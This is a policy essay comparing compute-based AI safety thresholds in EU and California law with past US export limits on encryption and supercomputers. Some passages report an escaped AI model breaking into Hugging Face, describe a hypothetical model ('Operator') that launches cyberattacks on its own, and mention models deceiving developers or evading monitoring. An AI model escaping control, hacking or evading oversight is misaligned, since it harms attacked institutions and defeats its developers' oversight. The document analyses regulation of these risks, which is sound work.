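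Developers can estimate the number of training operations by multiplying a model's parameters by the tokens it learns from and by six, because each parameter takes part in about six operations per token. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, just enough for the presumption to apply. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold. It can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

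Developers of these models must test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties also apply to open-weight models, which the American framework leaves out.

The Code of Practice sets out how a developer can meet these duties. It defines cyber offence as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical systems. A model can create this risk by making it much easier for new attackers to start or making attacks much more damaging. The definition therefore covers both Tutor, the hypothetical coach for beginners, and Operator, which attacks on its own.

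A company that signs the Code must define measurable tiers of model capability for each systemic risk, including at least one tier that its model has not yet reached. It must also explain how it decides whether the risk at each tier is acceptable, allowing a safety margin in case its tests are wrong, and estimate when its models will reach the next tier. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must fix the problem before release, or restrict or withdraw a model that is already on sale.

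The Code itself sets no tiers or maximum probability of harm. Magic's threshold, a tenfold cut in the cost of finding zero-days, would fit the Code's requirements well. Google's threshold of "sufficient uplift" would be harder to defend as measurable.

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and order a developer to restrict or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies with the Act in some other way.

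### California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. It applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the European figure. The heaviest duties fall only on developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year, according to the National Law Review. A start-up funded by investors rather than revenue could therefore avoid most of these duties, even if it trained the most capable model for hacking.

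SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

That wording covers Operator but leaves out Tutor, because with Tutor a person carries out the attack. The law counts expert-level help from a model as a catastrophic risk when someone is making a biological or chemical weapon, but has no equivalent provision for hacking. Most companies' uplift thresholds, such as Amazon's and Microsoft's, therefore cover a danger that California's definition omits.

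The damage figure can also be hard to apply. Suppose Operator uses the flaw in Tern, the document reader, to attack 1,000 hospitals at once, and each loses $1.2 million. The total is $1.2 billion, but if half of that is lost income from cancelled operations, a court might count only $600 million as damage to property. If a thousand criminals each attacked one hospital in separate incidents, none of the incidents would reach the figure.

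Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they set and apply thresholds for catastrophic risk, and must follow it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of any such company's annual revenue.

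Pho reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) that SB 53 did not cover the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the gap a mistake. The gap may come from the law's definition of a critical incident. A developer generally has to report an escaped model only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic harm, or if it deceives the developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

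The EU's Code has a wider definition. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days, or within two days if the model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. It is less clear whether those deadlines apply to an internal test like OpenAI's.

### One company's answer to both laws

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as both the company's published framework for California and the public summary of its European framework. It is separate from the Preparedness Framework, under which OpenAI rated Astra Critical.

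The legal document sets a much lower threshold for harm than the Preparedness Framework. A risk is systemic under the document if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. The NotPetya attack caused about ten times that financial loss but fell well short of severe harm under the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI's definition of cyber offence follows the Code almost word for word. It then sets three tiers:

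| Tier | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Give help no better than public resources, or material technical help with known methods of attack |
| 2 | Give small organisations substantial uplift by removing bottlenecks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets |
| 3 | Find and exploit zero-days in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new strategies against hardened targets |

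Tiers 2 and 3 are close to the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels, so the lower definition of harm has not led to lower capability thresholds. A model far short of Tier 3 might still contribute to an attack that causes $1 billion in damage. OpenAI addresses this by judging the risk that remains after safeguards, without setting a maximum probability.

OpenAI's tiers also fit the Code imperfectly. The Code's definition includes lowering barriers for new attackers, but OpenAI's examples for the upper tiers are mostly about automation, so Tutor might stay in Tier 1 even if it taught thousands of beginners to use known methods. OpenAI calls its thresholds measurable, but none of the cyber tiers contains a number, and the document does not give the test scores that signal a model may have reached a tier.

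A larger problem is that OpenAI may have no tier above Astra, although the Code requires at least one that the model has not reached. Tier 3, the highest, uses the same two conditions as the Critical rating that OpenAI gave Astra in September 2026. If Astra is in Tier 3, OpenAI would need to add a fourth tier, perhaps for models that can break industrial control systems or find mathematical weaknesses in encryption.

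OpenAI's commitments also differ between the two frameworks. In the Preparedness Framework, it committed to halting development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In the legal framework, it promises only to withhold a model from deployment while the risk is unacceptable. The difference may reflect the documents' separate purposes, but California's penalties also give companies a reason to promise less. A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

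OpenAI OpCo is responsible for legal compliance in the United States, and OpenAI Ireland, which has its own board to oversee systemic risk, is responsible for it in the EU. The Irish board and the parent foundation's safety committee both see important changes to the framework. OpenAI must publish those changes, and its reasons for them, within 30 days.

### Claude models below California's threshold

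In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. That figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the initial training on text, according to a clarification relayed in a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

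The disclosure matters much more in California than in Europe:

| Operations used in training | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>25</sup> | Covered if its capabilities qualify or the Commission designates it | Not covered |
| More than 10<sup>25</sup>, up to 10<sup>26</sup> | Presumed to have systemic risk | Not covered |
| More than 10<sup>26</sup> | Presumed to have systemic risk | Covered, with most duties only for large developers |

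The EU's presumption would apply to a Claude model unless its training used less than a tenth of Kaplan's compute figure. Even then, the Act would cover the model if its capabilities matched those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, based on criteria that include benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users.

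California has no such fallback. In 2025, the Legislature narrowed the bill to meet opponents' objections and removed models below the compute threshold, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Anthropic remains covered as long as at least one of its models has crossed the threshold. A commenter replying to backslashN guesses that Mythos and Fable probably have.

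The duties apply only to models above the threshold. If a Claude model trained with 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations attacked a hospital network on its own, SB 53 would not require Anthropic to report it, however great the damage. Anthropic publishes safety documents for its models anyway, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not depend on a legal compute threshold, but companies can change voluntary practices at any time.

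The two laws also count operations differently. California's law counts those used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, so a developer cannot reset the count by releasing an improved version of an old model. The AI Act's explanatory text also includes the computation used to generate synthetic data (training material written by another model).

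Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train a model on data that took another 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> to generate. The total is 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> by the EU's method. California's law does not mention synthetic data, so the developer could argue that its total is 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> and that the law does not cover the model. Neither text mentions the compute used to train the larger model that generated the data, even though the smaller model may have learned many of its skills from the larger one.

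### Is compute a good trigger?

The best reason to use compute is that developers can usually tell months before release whether the law will apply, because they have to reserve chips and plan the training run. A capability test can't be run until the model exists, and by then the model may already be dangerous, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

A developer also cannot lower the training compute figure by testing badly, as it can with a cyber evaluation score, and a model cannot hide from its developer how many operations were used to train it.

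*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends that regulators use compute as a first filter for models that deserve closer attention, update the threshold, and add other measures. Both laws broadly follow the first recommendation, since crossing the threshold leads to an assessment and does not mean a model is dangerous.

But training compute has become a less accurate filter. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, initial training used 90% to 99% of a model's total compute when the EU drafted its law, and more initial training generally produced a better model. Developers now get much of their improvement from reinforcement learning, synthetic data and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs), and rules often don't count some of the compute used for these methods.

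Better methods also reduce the compute needed for a given capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that they do so by a factor of about six each year. If that rate held, a model that needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations when Newsom signed SB 53 would have needed only about 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> by December 2026, fourteen months later. Models about as capable as those California's threshold was written to cover would then have fallen below it. The rate is uncertain and may differ for hacking, but Kaplan's disclosure fits the same pattern.

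A fixed threshold can also cover too many models, because companies keep buying more chips. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10<sup>25</sup> operations by the end of 2028. Many of them will be far behind the frontier by then. Raising the threshold would spare their developers unnecessary work, but it would also exempt more of the efficient models.

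The count is also much harder for outsiders to check than for the developer. Epoch AI estimates, as reported by Our World in Data, that training Astra took about 9.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, more than nine times California's threshold. About half of the notable models in Epoch's database have no compute figure, and Kaplan says that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. Before his article, someone relying on those estimates could have wrongly concluded that SB 53 covered some models.

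Training compute is an especially poor guide to hacking ability when a developer trains an existing model further to write exploits, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Cyber, because the extra training may add little to the total compute.

These weaknesses are tolerable if the law has another way to cover a dangerous model. The Commission's power of designation makes the EU's design better than California's, provided the Commission is willing to use it. California could fix much of the problem by extending SB 53 to any model from a covered developer that performs as well on cyber tests as a model already above the threshold. This would affect only companies that already have a framework, so small developers would not become subject to the law.

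Limits could also be based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its initial training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that companies use it, along with other measurements, to set common limits on development. But according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, so a limit on loss would have treated all three alike. Kaplan instead proposes combining tests of finished models with measures of how well they evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building its successors. That would cover more of what matters, but it would bring back the testing difficulties that made compute attractive.

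### Changing the thresholds

The Commission can amend the EU's figure itself, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. In California, only the Legislature can change the definitions. Earlier drafts of SB 53 gave that power to the attorney general, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. Under the final law, the state's technology department only recommends updates each year, starting by 1 January 2027.

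According to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the California Department of Technology must consider whether developers can tell early that a definition covers them, whether the definition is simple, and whether outsiders can check it. The first two criteria favour compute over capability tests. The third could justify requiring developers to disclose their operation counts to the state.

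Newsom's advisers have recommended that California go further by setting minimum safety standards, requiring independent testing and gaining the power to shut down a model in an emergency. His office announced the recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under such a system, companies would no longer set their thresholds alone. Legislators introduced a set of AI bills in December, some of them on independent oversight.

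New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. It gives them 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes a law with similar aims that Illinois has passed.

Congress may override all three. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft that had not been formally introduced by early December 2026, would impose a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). A federal framework would replace them. The EU's rules would still apply, so American companies that sell their models in Europe would have to keep writing risk tiers for the Commission even if California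 could no longer require them.

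## Encryption and fast computers: export limits set by a number

California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> training operations resembles two earlier limits in American export law. In the 1990s, one number determined whether a company could freely sell encryption abroad, and another did the same for fast computers. Technology soon outpaced both numbers. Officials left the main encryption limit at 56 bits and gradually removed most of the duties attached to it, while for computers they kept the duties and raised the limit almost a thousandfold in ten years.

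### Forty bits

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. Without a better method, an attacker must try keys until one works, so key length is a simple measure of how hard a message is to read without the key. This measure is reliable only while nobody finds a mathematical weakness like those that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026.

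Until 1996 the US Munitions List, which covers weapons such as tanks and missiles, also covered encryption. Exporting it required a licence from the State Department, which took advice from the NSA. In 1992 the software industry negotiated a faster procedure for products with keys of up to 40 bits. Suppose Tern's makers were American and in 1995 added encryption so that hospitals could email scanned documents. They could have sold a version with 128-bit keys at home, but would probably have needed a 40-bit version for hospitals in France. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, produced a 128-bit version for the US and a 40-bit version for export.

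The NSA wanted short keys abroad so that it could read the messages it intercepted. But anyone else who intercepted a message could also try every possible key. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, used about 120 workstations and a few larger machines to find a 40-bit key from Netscape's export browser in eight days. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student in California, found another 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 computers.

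By then the government had begun to raise the limit. In May 1996 a committee of the National Research Council recommended free export of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher with a 56-bit key that the government had adopted in 1977. In November President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. Companies could then export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop key recovery, a way for the authorities to obtain a user's key. According to *Cracking DES*, a page by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, the government refused to license any secure product for export without key recovery. The administration dropped that condition for 56-bit products in September 1998.

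### Twelve seconds and nine days

Two months earlier, EFF had shown how little protection 56 bits gave. It had built a machine whose custom chips held more than 37,000 search units, each trying different keys at the same time. When a unit found a key that seemed to produce readable text, a PC checked it more strictly. Rambus' *DES Key Search* gives the machine's speed as more than 92 billion keys a second, while EFF put it at more than 88 billion. The whole project cost less than $250,000.

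At 90 billion keys a second, the machine would take this long to try every key:

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 9 days |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 6.5 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> | 120 billion billion years |

On average, a search finds the right key after trying half of the possible keys. Dr. Dobb's Journal's *The Current State of DES* (1998) therefore puts the average time to find a DES key at 4.5 days. In its first public test, a contest run by the company RSA, the machine found the key in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the keys.

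Luck can make such records misleading. Two earlier teams had won similar contests by sharing the work among many computers on the internet. CBS News reported that the first team took five months and the second took 39 days. In his foreword to EFF's book about the machine, the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie pointed out that the first team found its key after searching 25% of the possibilities and the second after searching 85% (Diffie (1998)). On these figures, the second team tried keys about 13 times as fast as the first, though it finished only about four times as fast.

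Key length at least made it possible to predict when a limit would become obsolete. If the number of keys an attacker can try for a given sum doubles every 18 months, each doubling cancels one bit. Raising a limit from 40 to 56 bits would therefore delay its obsolescence by 24 years. At that rate, a machine that cost as much as EFF's could have tried every 56-bit key in 12 seconds by 2022.

### Keeping out criminals but not the NSA

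An ideal limit would have allowed keys long enough to stop criminals but short enough for the NSA to break. Suppose a gang can break keys of up to 46 bits. An agency with 1,000 times as much money can try 1,000 times as many keys, but it can only break keys about ten bits longer, because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. Keys of 47 to 56 bits would stop the gang but not the agency. But the gang can record a message and break it later. If it gains one bit every 18 months, it will be able to break a 56-bit key in 15 years, so no key in that range would protect a patient's records for longer than that.

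The software company Lotus found a way to make its encryption easier for the NSA to break than for anyone else. In 1996 the international version of Notes, its email program, used 64-bit keys but sent 24 of the bits in a form that only the NSA could read. The NSA then had to guess only 40 bits, while everyone else had to guess all 64. On EFF's machine, guessing 40 bits would take 12 seconds and guessing 64 would take six and a half years. The drawback for foreign customers was that they had to let the NSA read their email.

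The security agencies' best argument for short keys was that the NSA needed to search large amounts of foreign traffic as well as read a few chosen messages. A machine as fast as EFF's could find about 14,000 40-bit keys a day, but only one 56-bit key every four or five days. Louis Freeh, the director of the FBI, also warned that strong encryption would hamper investigations into terrorism and organised crime. The export limit could help the agencies even if some criminals avoided it, because most people use whatever encryption comes with their software.

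Companies replied that foreign customers could buy strong encryption elsewhere. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, at least 167 of which used strong ciphers. A foreign army or a careful criminal could therefore get round the limit, but ordinary users did not necessarily do so, and millions of them had the export versions of American browsers. The National Research Council's committee, most of whose members had received classified briefings, partly agreed with both sides and recommended that the government relax the controls step by step but keep some.

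### Bernstein and the rules of 2000

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the licensing system itself. He had written Snuffle, a short program that turned a hash function into a cipher. A hash function condenses a message into a short fingerprint, and the government did not restrict the export of hash functions. In 1992 the State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to publish its source code, the form of a program that people write and read. He sued in 1995, with EFF's support.

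In 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that source code is speech, and later that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. In May 1999 two of three appeal judges agreed with her. They objected mainly to the procedure, because officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. They did not rule on whether 56 bits was the right limit for commercial products.

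The full appeals court then decided to hear the case again, which cancelled that ruling, but the government changed its rules before the hearing. From January 2000, companies could export products with keys of any length to most private customers after a single technical review. They could also sell retail products to foreign governments, except in embargoed countries. Programmers could put source code online if they notified the government. A judge dismissed the rest of Bernstein's case in 2003, after government lawyers said they would not enforce the remaining rules against his work.

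The lawsuit was only one source of pressure. More than half of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to remove most of the limits, and EFF's machine had made it hard to argue that 56-bit keys were safe.

### Export keys in 2015

Netscape had built export ciphers into SSL, the system that protects web traffic, so that American servers could communicate with foreign browsers. After 2000 hardly anyone needed these ciphers, but many servers still accepted them. The export rules had also set a 512-bit limit on the keys that a browser and server use to agree on a shared secret. These keys have to be much longer than those for ciphers like DES, because there are faster ways to break them than trying every possible key.

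In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack that could let someone who controlled a café's wireless network read the password of a hospital clerk logging in over it. The attacker changes the browser's opening message so that it requests an export key, and the server replies with a 512-bit one. The browser should reject this key because it had not requested one, but a flaw in software from Apple, Microsoft and the OpenSSL project made it accept. The attacker can then read the password after finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give the key. This calculation took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing. Many servers used the same export key until someone restarted them, so an attacker could do the calculation in advance.

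At the time of the announcement, about 37% of websites with browser-trusted certificates would accept an export key. The NSA's public website was one of them.

Logjam, which researchers announced two months later, worked against a different method of agreeing on a secret. The flaw was in the protocol's design, so even a browser without programming errors was at risk. Most of the attacker's work depended on a large prime number that the server used, and 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same one. After a week of calculations for that number, the researchers could break each connection in about a minute.

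Neither flaw is known to have led to a large theft, and browser makers fixed both. But 15 years after the government abandoned the limit, it was still putting people at risk, including Americans, whom it was never meant to affect.

### What remains of the key-length limit

The 56-bit limit is still in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among some forty states on exports of weapons and dual-use goods. *Key Length*, a guide from the US Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, explains that controls apply to ciphers with keys of more than 56 bits. For the keys that FREAK attacked, the limit is still 512 bits. Current phones and browsers use much longer keys, so exceeding the limit no longer makes a product unusual.

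Exemptions now largely determine which encryption products are controlled. One exemption on the Wassenaar list covers products that anyone can buy from a shop and whose encryption the user cannot easily change. It used to apply only to keys of up to 64 bits, until the members removed the limit and the Bureau of Industry and Security followed. Governments still control some specialised products. Global Affairs Canada's *Export permits for cryptographic items* says this is because cryptography could threaten national and international security.

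The limit probably gave the NSA several years of easier access to ordinary people's communications. The agency has not published enough for outsiders to judge how valuable that was. The limit did little to stop determined people from getting strong encryption, and Tern's makers would have lost foreign customers or given them poor protection. The government could have gained most of the benefit with less harm by raising the limit regularly and requiring companies to remove each old cipher once they no longer needed it.

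### Measuring a computer

The government limited exports of fast computers because other countries could use them to design nuclear weapons, break codes or track submarines. Until the mid-1980s it controlled the sale of nearly all computers to communist countries. Personal computers made this impractical, so officials needed to define "supercomputer".

In 1984 the United States and Japan, the main manufacturers of fast computers, agreed to coordinate their exports. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the US government, reports that the two countries did not publish the terms and that companies came to regard licensing decisions as arbitrary. AI companies made much the same complaint in 2026 about a framework they had to memorise.

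The government later published a formula for calculating a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). It counted the operations each processor could perform under ideal conditions, gave less weight to those on shorter numbers, and combined the results. For example, a single processor that could perform a billion operations a second on 64-bit numbers scored 1,000 MTOPS, while one that could perform a billion a second on only 32-bit numbers scored about 667. Officials could calculate the score from the hardware design without running a test.

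The score ignored much of what makes a computer useful. A computer with too little memory could not run some programs, however fast its processors. A computer the size of a refrigerator might be ideal for designing an aircraft but useless on board. Two computers with the same score could therefore pose quite different risks.

### Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart's test

Goodman and colleagues argued that export limits on computers made sense only if some dangerous uses required a fast computer, hostile countries were capable of pursuing those uses, and there was a practical way to control who got the computers. The first and third conditions give a range for the limit.

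The bottom of the range is the speed of the fastest computers that governments can no longer control. These might be small machines, sold by the thousand through independent dealers, that buyers can make faster by adding processors. The study assumed that a model became uncontrollable about two years after it went on sale, by which time many owners would be reselling it. It also took account of computers that Russia, China and India could build themselves. In 1995 it put the uncontrollable level at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS.

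The top of the range is the lowest speed required for a dangerous use that computers whose export can't be controlled are unable to handle. To find it, the researchers asked people who worked on military projects to name the smallest computer that could do the job, then looked up its score. Several research projects, such as the design of underwater sensors, needed about 7,000 MTOPS. A group of military operations, including detailed weather forecasting, needed at least 10,000.

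A workable limit in 1995 therefore lay between about 5,000 and 7,000 MTOPS. A lower limit would have been unenforceable because it would have covered computers whose sale nobody could stop. A limit of 8,000 would have been enforceable but would have let foreign militaries buy computers for the sensor work. Cautious officials could choose the bottom of the range to control as much as possible, while those who wanted more exports could choose the top.

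Many dangerous uses needed too little computing power for any export limit to prevent them. A large share of some 600 military research applications needed less than 1,000 MTOPS. According to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), American engineers had designed the F-22 fighter on a computer rated at 958 MTOPS. A foreign country with an equally fast computer would still have needed the skills and factories to build the aircraft.

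### When the two levels cross

The researchers expected the uncontrollable level to reach about 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and to exceed 16,000 before the end of the decade. At 7,500, it would pass the speed needed for the sensor work, and no export limit would then keep a foreign navy from doing that work. A limit of 7,000 would be unenforceable, because the navy could get a fast enough computer through a dealer, and a limit of 8,000 would only block computers faster than the navy needed.

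Other uses might still justify a limit. In 1997 officials could have moved it to between 7,500 and 10,000 MTOPS to protect weather forecasting. But a limit in that range would also lose its justification within a few years, unless new uses appeared that needed even faster machines. The researchers thought such uses would appear, as they always had.

The two levels can move closer together as uncontrollable computers get faster and better algorithms reduce the speed that a given problem requires. Better training methods have similarly reduced the compute needed for a given AI capability. The same test applies to restrictions on closed AI models, since open-weight models raise the level that nobody can control.

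Goodman and colleagues proposed a procedure for deciding when to abandon the limit on computer exports. Officials would list every dangerous use they wanted to prevent, then remove any that computers whose export could not be controlled could handle at a similar total cost, including the time of the people involved. If nothing remained on the list, the limit would have no purpose. Officials could still control something else that a use depended on, such as manufacturing technology. The researchers wanted a review at least once a year, because earlier reviews had tended to happen only after companies complained loudly enough.

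An export limit that no longer stops anyone from getting a computer can still be useful, because the government learns from licence applications who is buying. Goodman and colleagues suggested this as a reason to choose the low end of their range. But identifying buyers is a much weaker purpose than denying them computers, and the most worrying buyers are the least likely to apply.

### From 195 to 190,000

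The limit was 195 MTOPS in 1992 and 1,500 in 1994. After the Stanford study, the Clinton administration divided countries into four tiers. From January 1996 Western Europe and Japan needed no licences, while countries such as Iran could buy almost nothing. Russia and China were in the third tier, where the limit was 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian ones. McLoughlin and Fergusson record how quickly the civilian limit then rose:

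| Date | Limit for civilian buyers in Russia and China |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 (now for military buyers too) |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Between 1992 and 2002 the limit doubled about once a year. By 2004 new desktop computers scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so many office PCs would have needed a licence under the 1996 civilian limit.

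The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, thought the 1996 decision rested on weak evidence. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) says that the Stanford researchers had not shown that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. For instance, the researchers suggested that tracking could become difficult at anywhere from 200 to several thousand units. They also had not assessed what hostile countries could do with the computers, although the government had asked them to. They replied that the government did not collect the necessary data.

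GAO also found that Russia and China could not readily buy unrestricted computers above 2,000 MTOPS from other countries. This undercuts the industry's claim that foreign rivals would take the sales. It does less to answer the Stanford argument, which was mainly about American computers that dealers and previous owners resold. Officials could not explain why they had set the military limit at 2,000, well below the level that the study considered controllable.

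Licences fell from 395 in the 1995 financial year to 42 in 1997. Exporters now had to work out for themselves whether a Chinese buyer was civilian or military, often without the information the government had. As a result, 17 computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine.

Congress responded in late 1997 by requiring exporters to notify the government before selling a computer of more than 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country, and officials to visit the computer afterwards. The president could raise the notification level only after sending Congress a justification and waiting six months. This gave legislators a say but made the level slower to revise, while computer speeds were doubling every year or two. By January 2002 officials had a backlog of about 700 visits, some of them to computers that no longer needed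 a licence.

Forecasts could also lead officials to set the limit too high. The Bush administration justified 190,000 MTOPS partly by predicting that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips would soon be widely available. GAO later surveyed ten companies and found that only one had such a system. According to IT World Canada, GAO called the decision "analytically weak".

### Clusters and a new measure

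The limits applied to individual computers, but buyers could connect many small ones into a cluster. Three computers just below the limit of 28,000 MTOPS would have a combined theoretical speed of about 84,000 MTOPS. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that engineers had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from ordinary parts, and concludes that the controls were ineffective. An Indian research centre also had a cluster made from ordinary parts, although GAO does not give its speed.

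A cluster could not fully replace a supercomputer. Officials at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build, because without the manufacturer's software people had to schedule the work and move the data by hand. Some problems also could not be divided among separate machines. Still, foreign scientists who could not get a supercomputer could use a cluster and accept slower work.

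In 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with Adjusted Peak Performance, which the Wassenaar members had agreed on the previous December. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) describes two flaws in the old measure. Cheap chips had become very good at operations on short numbers, which are useful for video and sound, and this could double their MTOPS score without making them better at scientific work. MTOPS also failed to distinguish clusters of ordinary chips from vector computers, which are specialised machines that apply one instruction to a list of numbers at once.

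The new measure counts only calculations on numbers of at least 64 bits, in trillions per second (teraflops). It multiplies the total by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. The limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, so a vector computer needed a licence above about 0.83 teraflops and any other computer above 2.5. Officials chose that limit partly because Chinese institutions had already built powerful clusters from ordinary parts. In effect, they applied half of the Stanford test by considering what they could no longer control.

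The limit has continued to rise. Wassenaar members revise their lists at annual meetings, and the United States raised the computer limit after the 2009, 2011, 2013 and 2015 meetings. In the list published by the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department, the limit is now 70 weighted teraflops, 93 times the 2006 level.

### Did the computer limits work?

Export controls on supercomputers probably worked during the Cold War. Goodman and colleagues found few cases in which hostile countries secretly obtained and used Western supercomputers. The Soviet Union's most powerful mass-produced machine of the mid-1980s, the Elbrus-2, had a lower rated speed than the American Cray-1 of 1976. The weakness of Soviet industry explains part of that gap, but it also made the controls more effective, because the Soviet Union could not easily build its own substitutes for Western machines.

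In 1986 India's weather bureau received a Cray supercomputer under safeguards that kept other scientists from using it. Indian scientists disliked the restrictions and the price, so they built their own computers from commercial chips. By 1992 they had one with a peak speed of 1.5 billion calculations a second. The controls delayed India by several years but also gave it a reason to develop an industry that the United States did not control.

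Supporters of strict limits thought the government had raised them too readily. A House committee under Christopher Cox concluded in 1999 that Chinese buyers had got round the rules and were clustering slower American computers. A 1998 Department of Energy study supports some of this concern. It found that fast computers would help China's nuclear programme most, especially if a treaty banned test explosions, and that India and Pakistan could make better use of computers of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS after their tests that May. But a country new to nuclear weapons could design a simple one on a personal computer, and for a more advanced design, good test data mattered more than computer speed.

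Companies argued that exports paid for the research that kept the United States ahead. That may be true in general, but in 2004 China bought only $780 million of American computers and components, about 3% of the industry's exports. Licence applications for China that year covered just $35 million of computer equipment, software and technology. By then, though, the limit was so high that few sales needed a licence, so these figures are weak evidence of what strict controls would have cost.

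The limits were most useful when a few companies made large machines for customers they knew. Once the fastest computers used the same chips as office computers, the limits could delay some buyers and help the government trace others, but they could not keep a well-funded country from most of the uses on the Stanford list. Recent controls address part of the clustering problem by restricting the chips themselves. The United States has restricted exports of advanced computing chips since 2022. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Federal Register, 2023) revised the performance limits a year later. A January 2026 rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) allows some chips to go to China only after an independent laboratory in the United States has tested their performance.

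## Intrusion software: export limits set by a description

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added a control on hacking tools to their export control list. Earlier controls on ciphers and computers set numerical limits that officials could check, and the list still contains the 56-bit encryption limit. The control on hacking tools has no number and relies on a description, as most AI developers' cyber thresholds do. Within two years, security researchers were protesting that the description also covered their own work.

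### Spyware sold to governments

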